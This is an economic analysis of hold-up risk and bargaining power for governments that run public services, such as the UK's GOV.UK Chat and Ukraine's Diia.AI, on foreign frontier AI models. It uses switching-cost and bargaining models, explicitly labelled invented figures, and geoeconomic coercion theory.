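# Hold-up risk and pricing power when countries depend on foreign frontier AI models

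## What a country buys when it buys access to a foreign model

A growing number of governments run parts of their public services on large language models owned by foreign companies. These artificial intelligence programs learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then read a document or a question and write a reply. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models, and nearly all of them come from the United States and China. A country that builds a service on one gets a powerful tool quickly, without having to train its own. It also comes to depend on the supplier, which develops the model and sells access to it, and on the supplier's home government, whose law the supplier must obey. Either can change the arrangement after the country has built its service around the model. How much that weakens the country's bargaining position depends largely on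 what it has built and what alternatives it has.

The United Kingdom is a well-documented case. Its Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has built GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance. It uses Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. According to the chatbot's public transparency record of October 2025 (GDS, *DSIT*), at most 2,000 people could use it then, in a four-week test. By May 2026, GDS had opened it to anyone who signed in to the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users (Trendall 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

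Ukraine's government assistant, Diia.AI, runs on Google's Gemini and can carry out transactions as well as answer questions. People can now obtain residency certificates and pay traffic fines inside the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). By March 2026 the assistant had drawn more than 200,000 users but issued only about 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, so most people had presumably come to ask something. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, uses its own computers to run the language models that transcribe its phone calls and analyse customer feedback, but its staff's general assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs in Microsoft's cloud. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 12-month Australian agreement with OpenAI and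 assumes that many other agreements are confidential, so a full count is probably impossible.

### Calls, tokens and weights

An office that uses a frontier model normally doesn't have its own copy. Its software sends a request over the internet to computers that someone else operates, which run the model and send back its reply. The interface that accepts these requests is an API (application programming interface), and each exchange is an API call. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next unless someone builds it in, so the office's software usually has to send the standing instructions, the relevant rules, the claimant's letter and the question every time.

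Sellers charge for this traffic by the token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI has separate rates for input tokens (what the customer sends), cached input tokens (repeated text that its computers can reuse, such as standing instructions) and output tokens (what the model writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* costs $10 and $50.

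Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a pair of tools, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, to read about 25,000 letters from the public every day. Suppose a benefits office of that size sent Fable 5.2 seven or eight pages of rules and correspondence (5,000 tokens) for each letter and received a 500-token draft. Each letter would cost four cents for input and two for output, or roughly $1,500 a day and $550,000 a year. If the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before each draft, billed as output, the annual cost would be about $2.4 million. Either sum is small for a national benefits system. A price rise would have to be very steep before the token bill did much damage, and the larger costs of dependence lie outside that bill.

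The supplier keeps the model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini are closed models, meaning that their developers keep the weights and sell only the service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's packages for governments can include data storage inside the country and tools that suit the local language, but give the buyer no way to inspect or modify the underlying model.

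With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. DWP's letter-reading tools use one called BART, which Facebook's researchers released. The department runs its own copy in Amazon's cloud with no connection to the internet, so Facebook can't raise the price or shut it off. BART is old and very small, with about 406 million weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DWP uses BART to sort letters into categories, which is a far easier job than drafting a decision on a claim.

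A private instance, which falls between the public API and the downloaded model, is a closed model that a cloud company runs inside the customer's own account. Lu and colleagues list two advantages over ordinary API access: sensitive data stay within a perimeter the government has approved, and the version does not change without warning. GDS buys Claude this way through Amazon's Bedrock service, and in 2025 it specified one dated version of the model, but Anthropic still owns the weights.

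### From the claimant to the supplier's government

Suppose a benefits office in a country with no frontier developer answers claimants' questions on its website. When an application arrives, the office's software gathers the file, a foreign model drafts a decision, and a caseworker corrects and signs it.

The agency controls much of how the model is used. It writes the instructions, chooses which questions the model receives, and decides whether a human must approve its output. It can also stop using the model, but its staff would then have to go back to drafting by hand.

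Many agencies hire an integrator, a contractor that writes the software connecting the model to the agency's systems. Most of the developers on DWP's letter-reading tools came from the consultancy Accenture. An integrator has no power over the model, but it can raise its fees or move its people elsewhere, and the agency may then have nobody on staff who understands the code.

The cloud company rents out the computers and relays calls to the model. It can disrupt more than the model's supplier can, because an office tends to keep its other systems in the same cloud. GOV.UK Chat's question database, search index and the program that coordinates them all sit in Amazon's cloud, so if Amazon suspended the account, the whole service would stop, including the parts that don't depend on Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe.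 Meinhardt and colleagues read such commitments as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

The supplier sets the prices, versions and rules of use. By default, Anthropic retains data from customers of its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also diverts many queries on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. A benefits office will rarely ask about either subject, but it has no say in what future safeguards cover.

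The last party is the home government, with which the office has no contract. It can forbid the supplier or the cloud company to serve a given country, usually through export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners. Washington has promised partner countries "sovereign AI" on American technology, but Chavez (2026) observes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that it has not guaranteed that access will continue uninterrupted whatever happens to export licensing and policy. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can also compel a provider to hand over records in its possession, wherever in the world it stores them.

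### What the office builds around the model

A government can sign up for an API in an afternoon, but making a model fit for a public service takes years, and the buyer does most of that work. GDS made its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and opened the chatbot widely in May 2026. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by GDS data scientists, describes the work in between. The table lists the main pieces of that work and what would probably happen to each if GDS changed models.

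| What the office builds | What GDS built for GOV.UK Chat | Fate in a move |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model (the system prompt) | Repeated rewrites, with a fixed format for input and output | Largely lost; the new model needs its own wording |
| Routing and guardrails | Categories of question; filters before and after each answer | Rules survive; tuning starts again |
| Tests | Sample questions with ideal answers; routing cases | Survive |
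| Search index | About 100,000 pages in 700,000 pieces | Survives, unless the office also changes the program that encodes it |
| Security and legal approvals | Data protection assessment, security review, IT health check, attack testing | Redone, at least in part |
| Staff routines | Experts who read conversation logs and correct faults | Partly lost; staff know the old model's mistakes |
| Connections to records | Automatic feed of each new or revised page | Survive if they run through the office's own software |

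Test sets are the one asset that makes leaving easier. An office that holds a few thousand questions with correct answers can run a rival model through them and learn within days where it fails. The search index may have to be rebuilt, depending on which supplier is replaced. To find pages by meaning, GOV.UK Chat uses Titan, an Amazon program, to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. Replacing Claude would not affect this index, but leaving Amazon might mean encoding all 700,000 pieces again, because numbers from a different program would not be comparable. The computing job is modest, though someone would then have to check that the searches still work.

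A benefits office that uses a model to draft decisions would have more at stake than one whose chatbot points people to guidance. DWP put its letter-reading tools through a data protection assessment, an equality analysis, the government's internal auditors and an external assessment, even though those tools play no part in awarding benefits. Drafts of decisions would presumably need at least as much scrutiny, and an approval covers the system that the assessors examined. According to the OECD, the Gemini model behind Diia.AI is fine-tuned, meaning that it was trained further for its task. A customer that leaves also loses its fine-tuned version of a closed model and keeps only the training examples.

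Government offices do sometimes change model suppliers. GDS first built its chatbot on OpenAI's technology, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026), and later switched to Claude. The tool was still an experiment, with no large public relying on it and fewer approvals to repeat, so the switch is good evidence that an office can change suppliers early but weak evidence that it can do so late. Some agencies plan for later changes. In GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team explains that it can upgrade the system to new models as they appear, and the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge* recommends a modular design that does not depend on any particular model.

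### Hold-up, and three ways to be hurt

A baker rents a shop and spends her savings on a brick oven in the back wall. When the lease comes up for renewal, the landlord asks for a much higher rent. She would have refused it before she built the oven, but she pays it now because she can't move the oven and a new one elsewhere would cost more than the increase.

Economists call this hold-up, where one party uses the other's sunk, relationship-specific investment to obtain better terms than either expected at the start. "Sunk" means that the money cannot be recovered, and "relationship-specific" means that what it bought is worth much less with anyone else. The landlord can do this without having had a dishonest plan at the outset, because the tenant has already built. In the formal theory, the main limit on what the landlord can extract is the cost of moving, since the baker would leave if staying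 became more expensive. For the benefits office, the equivalent of the oven is its prompts, approvals and staff habits, and its switching cost is the money, time and service it would lose by moving to another model.

The most obvious way dependence can hurt the office is through higher prices. The supplier can raise the rate per token, or withdraw the cheap model the office budgeted for and leave only a more expensive one.

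Changes in terms or behaviour are harder to notice, because the bill may stay the same. A new version might write worse letters in the national language, decline questions its predecessor answered, or misread one housing rule in a hundred cases. New terms might let the supplier keep claimants' data for longer. If the office still runs its tests, they will catch some of these changes.

Withdrawal means calls to the model stop working. The supplier may retire a model, close an account or leave a market, and its home government may order it to do any of these. Anthropic has already told customers that one of its models, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable, and later that access was back. An interruption would hurt the benefits office less if it still had the caseworkers who used to write the decisions.

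### How few sellers there are

A country that wants to switch to another frontier model has few alternatives. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an index of government-backed AI projects in April 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by Chavez and two co-authors, puts 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China, and attributes virtually all of the top-ranked models to companies from those two countries. The computing figure is based on a June 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of where the large clusters of AI chips are located. American companies also own data centres abroad, so the share under American or Chinese control may well be higher.

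Alternatives include France's Mistral, strong Chinese models with published weights, and the 185 projects that governments had launched by June 2026. But more than three-fifths of those projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of that group involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS argues that a government building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its exposure to another layer of American technology.

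An alternative can therefore protect the benefits office against one party but not another. An office that can move between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has some defence against a price rise by any one of them, but an American order to stop serving its country would bind all three. An open-weight model frees the office from its developer, but if the copy runs in Amazon's cloud, as DWP's does, the American government can still cut off access through Amazon. Kela runs its transcription model on its own machines, so neither the developer nor the American government can cut it off, at least until the machines need replacing.

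## Theory of the supplier: prices after the buyer has invested

For now, this section leaves the home government aside and assumes that the supplier simply wants to earn as much as it can from a benefits office that already runs on its model. The question is how much more it can charge than it could have when the office signed. Economists had worked out most of the answer by the early 1990s, with printing presses and trade unions in mind.

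### Rents that appear after the purchase

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press that its owner installs for one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. This just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day for its purchase price spread over its life. The publisher then claims to be in financial trouble and offers less. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, and moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment almost to $3,500 and still keep the press. The owner continues printing but never recovers the full cost of the press.

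Economists call the exposed money a quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. The owner needs that money to justify buying the press, but not to keep running it. Here the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day, and the second publisher's offer protects $1,000 of it.

With a language model, the buyer has sunk money into the relationship. Klein and colleagues also considered how a supplier could squeeze a buyer. A newspaper with no other press available loses heavily if it misses an edition, so the press owner can demand more by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs, and the publisher will struggle to prove otherwise in court. An AI supplier that blamed a price rise on scarce chips would be about as hard to contradict, since its customers can't see its costs.

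Strong competition among suppliers before a contract is signed does not protect the buyer afterwards. The winning supplier gains an advantage over all its rivals because it controls something specific to the deal. The economist Oliver Williamson, who looked back over the field in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), called this change the "fundamental transformation".

A buyer's exposure also depends on how long it can wait. Klein and colleagues noticed that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. A book can come out a little late and be printed anywhere in the country, so its publisher depends less on any one printer. Similarly, an archive that uses a model to translate old files overnight is less exposed than an office that uses one to answer claimants while they wait.

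A contract that settled every future price and quality would remove the problem, but nobody can write one. The parties would have to agree now on how well a model must write letters in the national language in 2029. Economists call a contract that leaves some terms open "incomplete", and they call the power to decide those terms "residual rights of control". These rights normally belong to the owner. The supplier owns the weights, so it decides when to retire a version and what its filters block. A government could try to buy some of these rights, for instance by acquiring its own copy of the weights, but the supplier would then have less reason to keep improving that copy.

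### Cheap entry, dearer later

A buyer that faces high prices after it has invested may already have been compensated by a low initial price. In the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey of research on switching costs, two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier between periods costs the customer s. In the second period the rival would sell at its own cost, c₂, so the current supplier can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. Both suppliers know beforehand that winning the customer will be worth s later, so they bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s. Over both periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

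If each year costs the supplier 10 and switching would cost the customer 8, the customer pays 2 in the first year and 18 in the second. A government that faces a steep rise in the second year therefore hasn't necessarily lost anything, provided the first year was cheap enough. Free credits and cut-price pilots may be the supplier's later profit, given to the customer in advance. The customer doesn't need to foresee the rise, because competition between suppliers produces the discount anyway.

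The refund becomes less dependable under more realistic assumptions. With a switching cost of 15 in the same example, the first-year price would have to be minus 5, and a supplier that pays people to sign up attracts customers who take the money and leave. Suppliers may also spend the expected profit on advertising instead of discounts. Very cheap tokens in the first year encourage an office to give the AI model work that isn't worth the cost, and expensive tokens later make the office drop worthwhile work.

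How much a supplier can raise prices for locked-in customers depends largely on whether it can tell them from new ones. Where it negotiates each price separately, as it presumably does in a large government agreement, it can charge a locked-in customer more without losing others. A public rate per token applies to everyone, so raising it for old customers also drives away new ones. Farrell and Klemperer say this leads to a compromise price, which is higher for suppliers with many existing customers to exploit. In one of the models they discuss, the price is lower when the market is growing faster, because new customers matter more. If that holds for AI, the present boom should hold list prices down, but less so as growth slows. A small agency paying the public rate then has some protection that a ministry with a private contract has given up.

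Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. They also expect suppliers' profits to rise, although in 2006 they knew of no convincing evidence for this outside the laboratory. They cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of American federal agencies' mainframe computer purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why that vendor might suit them. This is consistent with lock-in, but it doesn't show that the agencies paid more.

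### Threatening to leave and being able to wait

Much of a country's bargaining power depends on the difference between a disagreement point and an outside option. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, explains this difference with the example of a woman selling her house. She can live in the house while she negotiates, so living there is her disagreement point, which is what she receives while talks are stalled and nobody has left. She could also sell to another buyer, but she gets that buyer's money only by ending the talks, so that offer is an outside option.

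A buyer can get a better price by improving her disagreement point, which is what she has during an impasse, even if she never walks away, because waiting hurts her less. A better outside option, which is what she would get by leaving, helps only if it beats what she would get by staying. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses the game behind this result, in which two sides take turns making offers and each refusal delays a deal. When offers follow quickly and both sides are equally patient, they share the surplus equally, where the surplus is whatever a deal adds to what they would have during an impasse. If one side can quit but would get less by quitting than from this deal, its threat to quit is not credible and does not change the price. If it would get more by quitting, the other side must match that amount but has no reason to offer more.

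Let V be the value of the service with the model, c the supplier's cost, d the buyer's disagreement point and o its outside option. If the supplier earns nothing from the buyer during a dispute, the buyer gets the larger of ½(V − c + d) and o, and the price is V minus that amount.

These figures for the benefits office are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The service is worth 100 with the model and 40 if caseworkers draft by hand, and serving the office costs the supplier 10. A deal therefore adds 50, and an equal split gives each side 25. A rival supplier offers an equally good model for 15, but moving to it would cost another 10 a year, with the migration spread over the life of the new system. An open-weight system would give a service worth 85 and cost 12 to run and 10 to migrate to. Each row of the table adds one alternative to drafting by hand.

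| Alternative | What the office gets from it | Price it pays the supplier | What the office keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting by hand only | 40 during a dispute | 35 | 65 |
| Rival supplier | 100 − 15 − 10 = 75, after leaving | 25 | 75 |
| Open-weight system, not yet built | 85 − 12 − 10 = 63, after leaving | 35 | 65 |
| The same system, already running | 85 − 12 = 73 during a dispute | 18.5 | 81.5 |

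The unbuilt open-weight system does not lower the office's price, because it would leave the office with 63, less than the 65 it gets by paying the full price, and the supplier can work that out too. People often treat any alternative as if it were available during the dispute, which here would wrongly give a price of 23.5.

Once the office has built the system, the same software lowers the price by 16.5, even though it is worse than the supplier's model and the office may never rely on it. In *Strategic bi-sourcing*, Beladi and Mukherjee (2008) similarly find that by making some of an input itself, at a higher cost than its supplier's, a manufacturer pays the supplier less for the rest.

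On price alone, a standby is worth at most 16.5, because that figure leaves out the cost of keeping computers and staff ready, even in years when the standby isn't used. It also leaves out the 10 a year that the office spent on the move. If the rival supplier already holds the price at 25, the standby lowers it by only another 6.5, which doesn't cover the 10. A government in that position would need a different reason to build one, such as keeping payments going if somebody cuts off the model.

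The office's ability to draft by hand matters in the same way. Suppose the office lets most of its caseworkers go, so that the service without the model is worth 20 instead of 40. If the office had no other alternative, the price would rise to 45 and the office would keep 55. But moving to the unbuilt open-weight system would leave it with 63, so it can now credibly threaten to switch, and the supplier can charge no more than 37. The supplier still gains 2 a year from the job cuts.

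Experiments partly support this theory. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested it on students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory. It predicted their deals much better than the usual method of splitting the difference above the outside option. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside option, the cost of delay, the chance that talks would end and which player moved first. Its data largely refuted the theory's precise predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Differences between treatments still tended to go in the predicted direction, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their exact size.

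The outcome also depends on the rules of the talks. In the standard game, a player who wants to quit must first hear one more offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer, the game has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a final offer works as a threat. They also call it worrying that other theorists reached very different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different bargaining model.

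A standby can also damage relations with the supplier. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option whose only use was to improve its bargaining position. A self-interested buyer would agree to a higher price, but the results broadly supported their hypothesis that buyers are less generous when they see such an investment as opportunistic. A company would probably react less strongly than a person in a laboratory, and a government can truthfully say that it needs a standby for outages.

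### Investment that never happens

The office first has to decide whether to build. Suppose integrating the model costs 80 once and the system lasts three years. The supplier quotes an opening price of 15 a year. If the price stays there, the office gains 45 a year over drafting by hand, or 135 in total, which leaves 55 after the integration cost. If the office expects the price to rise to 35 as soon as it has built the system, it expects to gain only 25 a year, or 75 in total, and lose 5 overall, so it doesn't build.

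Both lose as a result. The system would have added 150 over the three years, after the supplier's running costs, for an outlay of 80. If the supplier could have promised never to charge more than 33, the office would have come out 1 ahead and the supplier would have earned 69.

Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed the same thing for companies and trade unions. After a company buys machines, the union can reopen the wage agreement and take part of what the machines earn. The company therefore invests as if machines cost more than their purchase price, and the gap widens as the union's power grows. Beyond a certain level of power, the union itself ends up worse off because the company invests too little.

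Hold-up can also affect what the office builds. Suppose that spending 8 a year on links to its records would raise the service's value from 100 to 112, but only with the present supplier's model. Under an equal split, the price would rise by 6 and the office would get back only 6 of the 8 it spends, so it does not build the links. If the rival's offer caps the price instead, the office still keeps only the 75 that the rival would have given it, and the whole 12 goes to the supplier.

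This problem doesn't arise with work that would serve any model. If the links worked equally well with the rival, they would also raise the value of leaving by 12, and the office would keep the whole gain. Klein and colleagues expected buyers to protect themselves by making less specific investments. The modular design that the Norwegian health directorate recommends is an example. But software that has to work with every model can't make full use of any one of them.

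The example deliberately puts the office close to its break-even point. If integration cost 30 instead of 80, the office would build even if it expected to pay 35, and hold-up would only move money from the buyer to the supplier. Underinvestment is therefore a bigger worry for systems that are expensive to integrate, such as those that draft decisions, than for a chatbot that points people to guidance.

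### Remedies and their limits

A contract could fix the price at 15 for all three years, but Klein and colleagues doubted how much such contracts achieve, because someone has to foresee the contingencies, notice a breach and go to court over it. To illustrate the cost of enforcement, they cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation nearly three years later. Even a buyer with a valid claim may give way, because the supplier can threaten to interrupt the service during the dispute. Threatening to sue gives little leverage to an office that has benefits to pay on Friday and would not win its case for two years.

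A price cap gives a buyer little protection if nobody can write down the quality the supplier must provide. Farrell and Klemperer note that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. AI models are also harder to cap because suppliers charge per token, and their design choices affect how many tokens a task needs. The benefits office's bill for its letters would more than quadruple if the model began to reason at length before each draft, even if the rate per token stayed the same. A cap on the cost of each letter would prevent that increase, but it would reward the supplier for switching to a cheaper model.

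Klein and colleagues thought that businesses mostly rely on a less formal safeguard, the threat of losing future trade. In the example, raising one office's price from 15 to 35 earns the supplier an extra 60 over three years. A new customer paying 15 brings in 5 a year after costs, or 15 over the same period, so the increase is unprofitable if it scares off more than four such customers. A supplier that is still signing up whole countries therefore has good reason not to raise prices on existing customers, but less reason once it has signed up most of them. The threat also depends on other customers hearing about the increase, which confidential agreements make less likely. They may also not recognise a price rise if the supplier retires a cheap model and leaves only a more expensive one.

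A monopolist can sometimes earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor in after customers have adopted its product. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) analyses this for a product that customers must pay set-up costs to use. When those costs are large, customers who foresee a later price rise hold back, and the monopolist earns more by making the commitment. When they are small, customers sign anyway, so the supplier has no reason to commit. In the example, a second company with a licence to run the same model might hold the price to 25. The office would then expect to come out 25 ahead over the three years and would build, and the supplier would earn 45 instead of nothing.

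Selling a closed model through several clouds is a weak version of this, as long as the developer sets its own terms in each. Publishing the weights is the full version, because any company with enough computers can then offer the model. Developers who publish seem to have other motives, though. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to estimate what openness is worth to developers, and found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost. They attribute the rest to what developers learn from the people who adapt their models, which helps them improve the next generation. If a developer stopped learning much, it might well keep its next model closed. The office could keep running the weights it had downloaded, but its standby would fall further behind the frontier each year, and the 85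 in the table would shrink relative to the 100.

Buyers can also arrange a second source, at some cost. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information*, a theoretical study of procurement, weighs the value of being able to bring in a new supplier later against the resulting drop in the first supplier's expected future profit. That drop gives the first supplier less reason to offer a low price in the first year.

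### Where a government differs from the buyer in the models

The equal split assumes that both sides are equally patient, but a benefits office is usually less patient than its supplier. In the alternating-offers game, each side's share depends on how much delay hurts it. If delay hurts the office three times as much as the supplier, the supplier takes three-quarters of the surplus, and an office that can only fall back on drafting by hand pays 47.5 instead of 35. A government's patience is hard to predict because the claimants who suffer from a stalled service don't take part in the negotiation. A minister facing news coverage of unpaid families may settle within days, while an official who doesn't answer for the backlog might hold out for months.

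Many offices don't bargain; they receive a renewal quote and accept it or leave. In models where only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power. If the office could only go back to drafting by hand, it would accept any price up to 60. The open-weight system it hasn't built, an outside option that didn't affect the price when both sides bargained, would now cap the price at 37, because a supplier that asks for more loses the customer. So an office too small to negotiate can still benefit from a plan to build its own system, if the supplier believes the office would carry it out.

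The models also assume that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other. No finance ministry has a reliable figure for the value of better letters to claimants, and the supplier can only guess at it from tender documents and speeches. The supplier's uncertainty may help the buyer because, as Wickelgren points out, a bargainer who doesn't know the least the other side will accept may offer more than that to reduce the risk of a refusal. Uncertainty can also make negotiations break down when neither side wanted them to.

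The switching-cost model fits public budgets poorly. A company can save money from a cheap first year to pay for an expensive second one. An agency on an annual budget often has to return unspent money, and the officials who benefited from the pilot may have left by the time the contract is renewed. Procurement rules can prevent an agency from promising future business to reward a supplier's good behaviour. But the same rules may help the agency, because a legal duty to reopen the contract every few years makes its willingness to switch more credible than a private company's.

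Governments can also bargain together. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extend the theory to groups that can threaten to leave. Much as with one person's outside option in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the threat limits the deal only if the group could leave and make all its members better off. Several countries that planned to share an open-weight system could spread its cost, which might raise its value to each of them from 63 to above 65, and the supplier would then have to respond.

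All of these models assume that the supplier wants the sale. In every row of the table it serves the office, because even the lowest price, 18.5, is well above its cost of 10. Its home government may have different aims, and can order it to refuse a customer no matter how much the customer offers.

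## Theory of the supplier's government: access as leverage

A government that orders its companies to stop serving a country gives up the income from those sales. Threatening such an order can still be valuable, because the country may make concessions to keep its access. The government also has more leverage than any one supplier, because a single order can cover all of its companies.

### Trade as a source of power

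Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. As *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his argument, both sides gain from voluntary trade but need not gain equally. The side that would lose less by stopping has power over the other. For example, a supplier would hardly notice losing a benefits office that spends $2 million a year on tokens, but the office would have to go back to drafting by hand.

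Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries. Money and information now travel through networks, and *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that these tend to concentrate on a few hubs, partly because new users gain most by joining the hub that others already use. Banks around the world, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Weaponized interdependence means using a network in this way to gain a bargaining advantage.

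A hub also gives a government power over companies outside its territory. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, some of which may have had no presence in America. The foreign companies took the penalties seriously largely because the United States is important to the global financial network.

The government also needs domestic institutions that can compel the hub to comply. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging to monitor banks and to exclude them. The US government could also make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for making them cut other countries off.

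An API resembles a hub because the supplier or the cloud company could refuse every request if its government ordered it to, whereas a model running on the office's own machines has no such point of control.

### What a threat is worth

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a formal model, which assumes that contracts across borders are hard to enforce. A customer can take delivery and refuse to pay, and the supplier may recover only part of the money. The customer pays mainly because the supplier would otherwise never sell to it again.

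Clayton and colleagues give the example of China's Belt and Road lending, illustrated here with invented figures. A developing country borrows from a Chinese bank, and being able to borrow in future is worth 80 to it. It would rather default than repay more than 80, so the bank won't lend more than that. The country also buys machinery from a Chinese manufacturer, and that trade is worth 50 to it. If Beijing gets both companies to cut off a customer that defaults on either, the country would lose 130 by defaulting, so the bank can safely lend up to 130. Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat. They prove that a government does at least as well by linking all the relationships it controls as by leaving some out.

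Beijing can ask for something in return for the larger loan. If the extra credit is worth 12 to the country, it will accept any demand that costs it less than 12. Economists call this limit the participation constraint. Beijing could charge more for machinery or set interest above the market rate. It could also ask for a political concession. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China's requests that borrowers not recognise Taiwan fit this pattern.

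Political concessions can be worth more to a government than money. The target considers only its own loss from complying, which may be far smaller than the government's gain. When Washington pressed European companies to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, each one that agreed made the equipment less useful to everyone else, including companies that Washington could not press directly. If a concession costs the target 5 and is worth 50 to the government, the government will prefer it to a payment of 12, while a supplier that only wants revenue would take the payment.

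The enforcement part of this model matters little for AI, because an office that pays its token bill every month doesn't need a foreign government to guarantee that it will pay. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same economists study a blunter offer, in which the target must meet the demand or lose access. Let V be what the target earns with access, T the cost of meeting the demand, and V° what it would earn after losing access and rearranging its purchases as well as it could. The target complies as long as V − T is at least V°, so the demand can cost the target at most V − V°. Because the government makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets that full amount.

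The benefits office from the previous section shows how much this depends on whom the order covers. The figures are the same invented ones, in millions of dollars a year, but the office now has two equally good American rival suppliers instead of one. The table shows what the office keeps in each case, with the open-weight system, already running, as the standby.

| What the office has | Full access | One American supplier cut off | All American models cut off | American models and clouds cut off |
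|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standby | 75 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| Standby in an American cloud | 81.5 | 75 | 73 | 40 |
| Standby on its own machines | 81.5 | 75 | 73 | 73 |

Without a standby, the office loses nothing if Washington cuts off one supplier, because it can move to a rival. If Washington cuts off all three, the office loses 35, so it would accept any demand that cost it less. A standby reduces that loss to 8.5 if it keeps running, which it would not do in a cloud that the same order covers. A standby that keeps running is therefore worth much more as protection against a government than as a way to lower the price. The last column is optimistic for an office that keeps its other records in such a cloud, because without them it would struggle even to draft by hand.

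A country is unlikely to change its foreign policy to save one office $35 million a year, but a threat to its government can put much more at stake. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) shows that a hegemon, meaning a country able to make such threats, can combine the losses across a whole economy by threatening the government instead of individual companies. It can also use a threat in one sector to back a demand in another. For instance, Washington could threaten AI services in hospitals and benefits offices to get a country to change its telecoms policy. Governments are harder to exploit than companies in one respect, because they take into account how one company's compliance affects others at home, which each company would ignore.

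### Power near complete control

A hegemon's power over a country rises faster and faster as its control of an input nears 100 percent. Clayton and colleagues show this using a standard assumption from trade economics, that buyers treat different countries' products as imperfect substitutes with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 3, a 1 percent rise in the price of one country's product relative to another's reduces relative purchases of it by about 3 percent. Suppose that a hegemon controls a share ω of a country's spending on imports of some input, and withholds it. The cost of the imported input then rises by a factor of

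(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

At an elasticity of 3, the exponent is one half. Losing suppliers that provide 95 percent of the input leaves 5 percent, and the square root of 1/0.05 is about 4.5. The table compares this case with the elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use for goods (6) and financial services (1.78).

| Share withheld | Cost multiplier at σ = 6 | At σ = 3 | At σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
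| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

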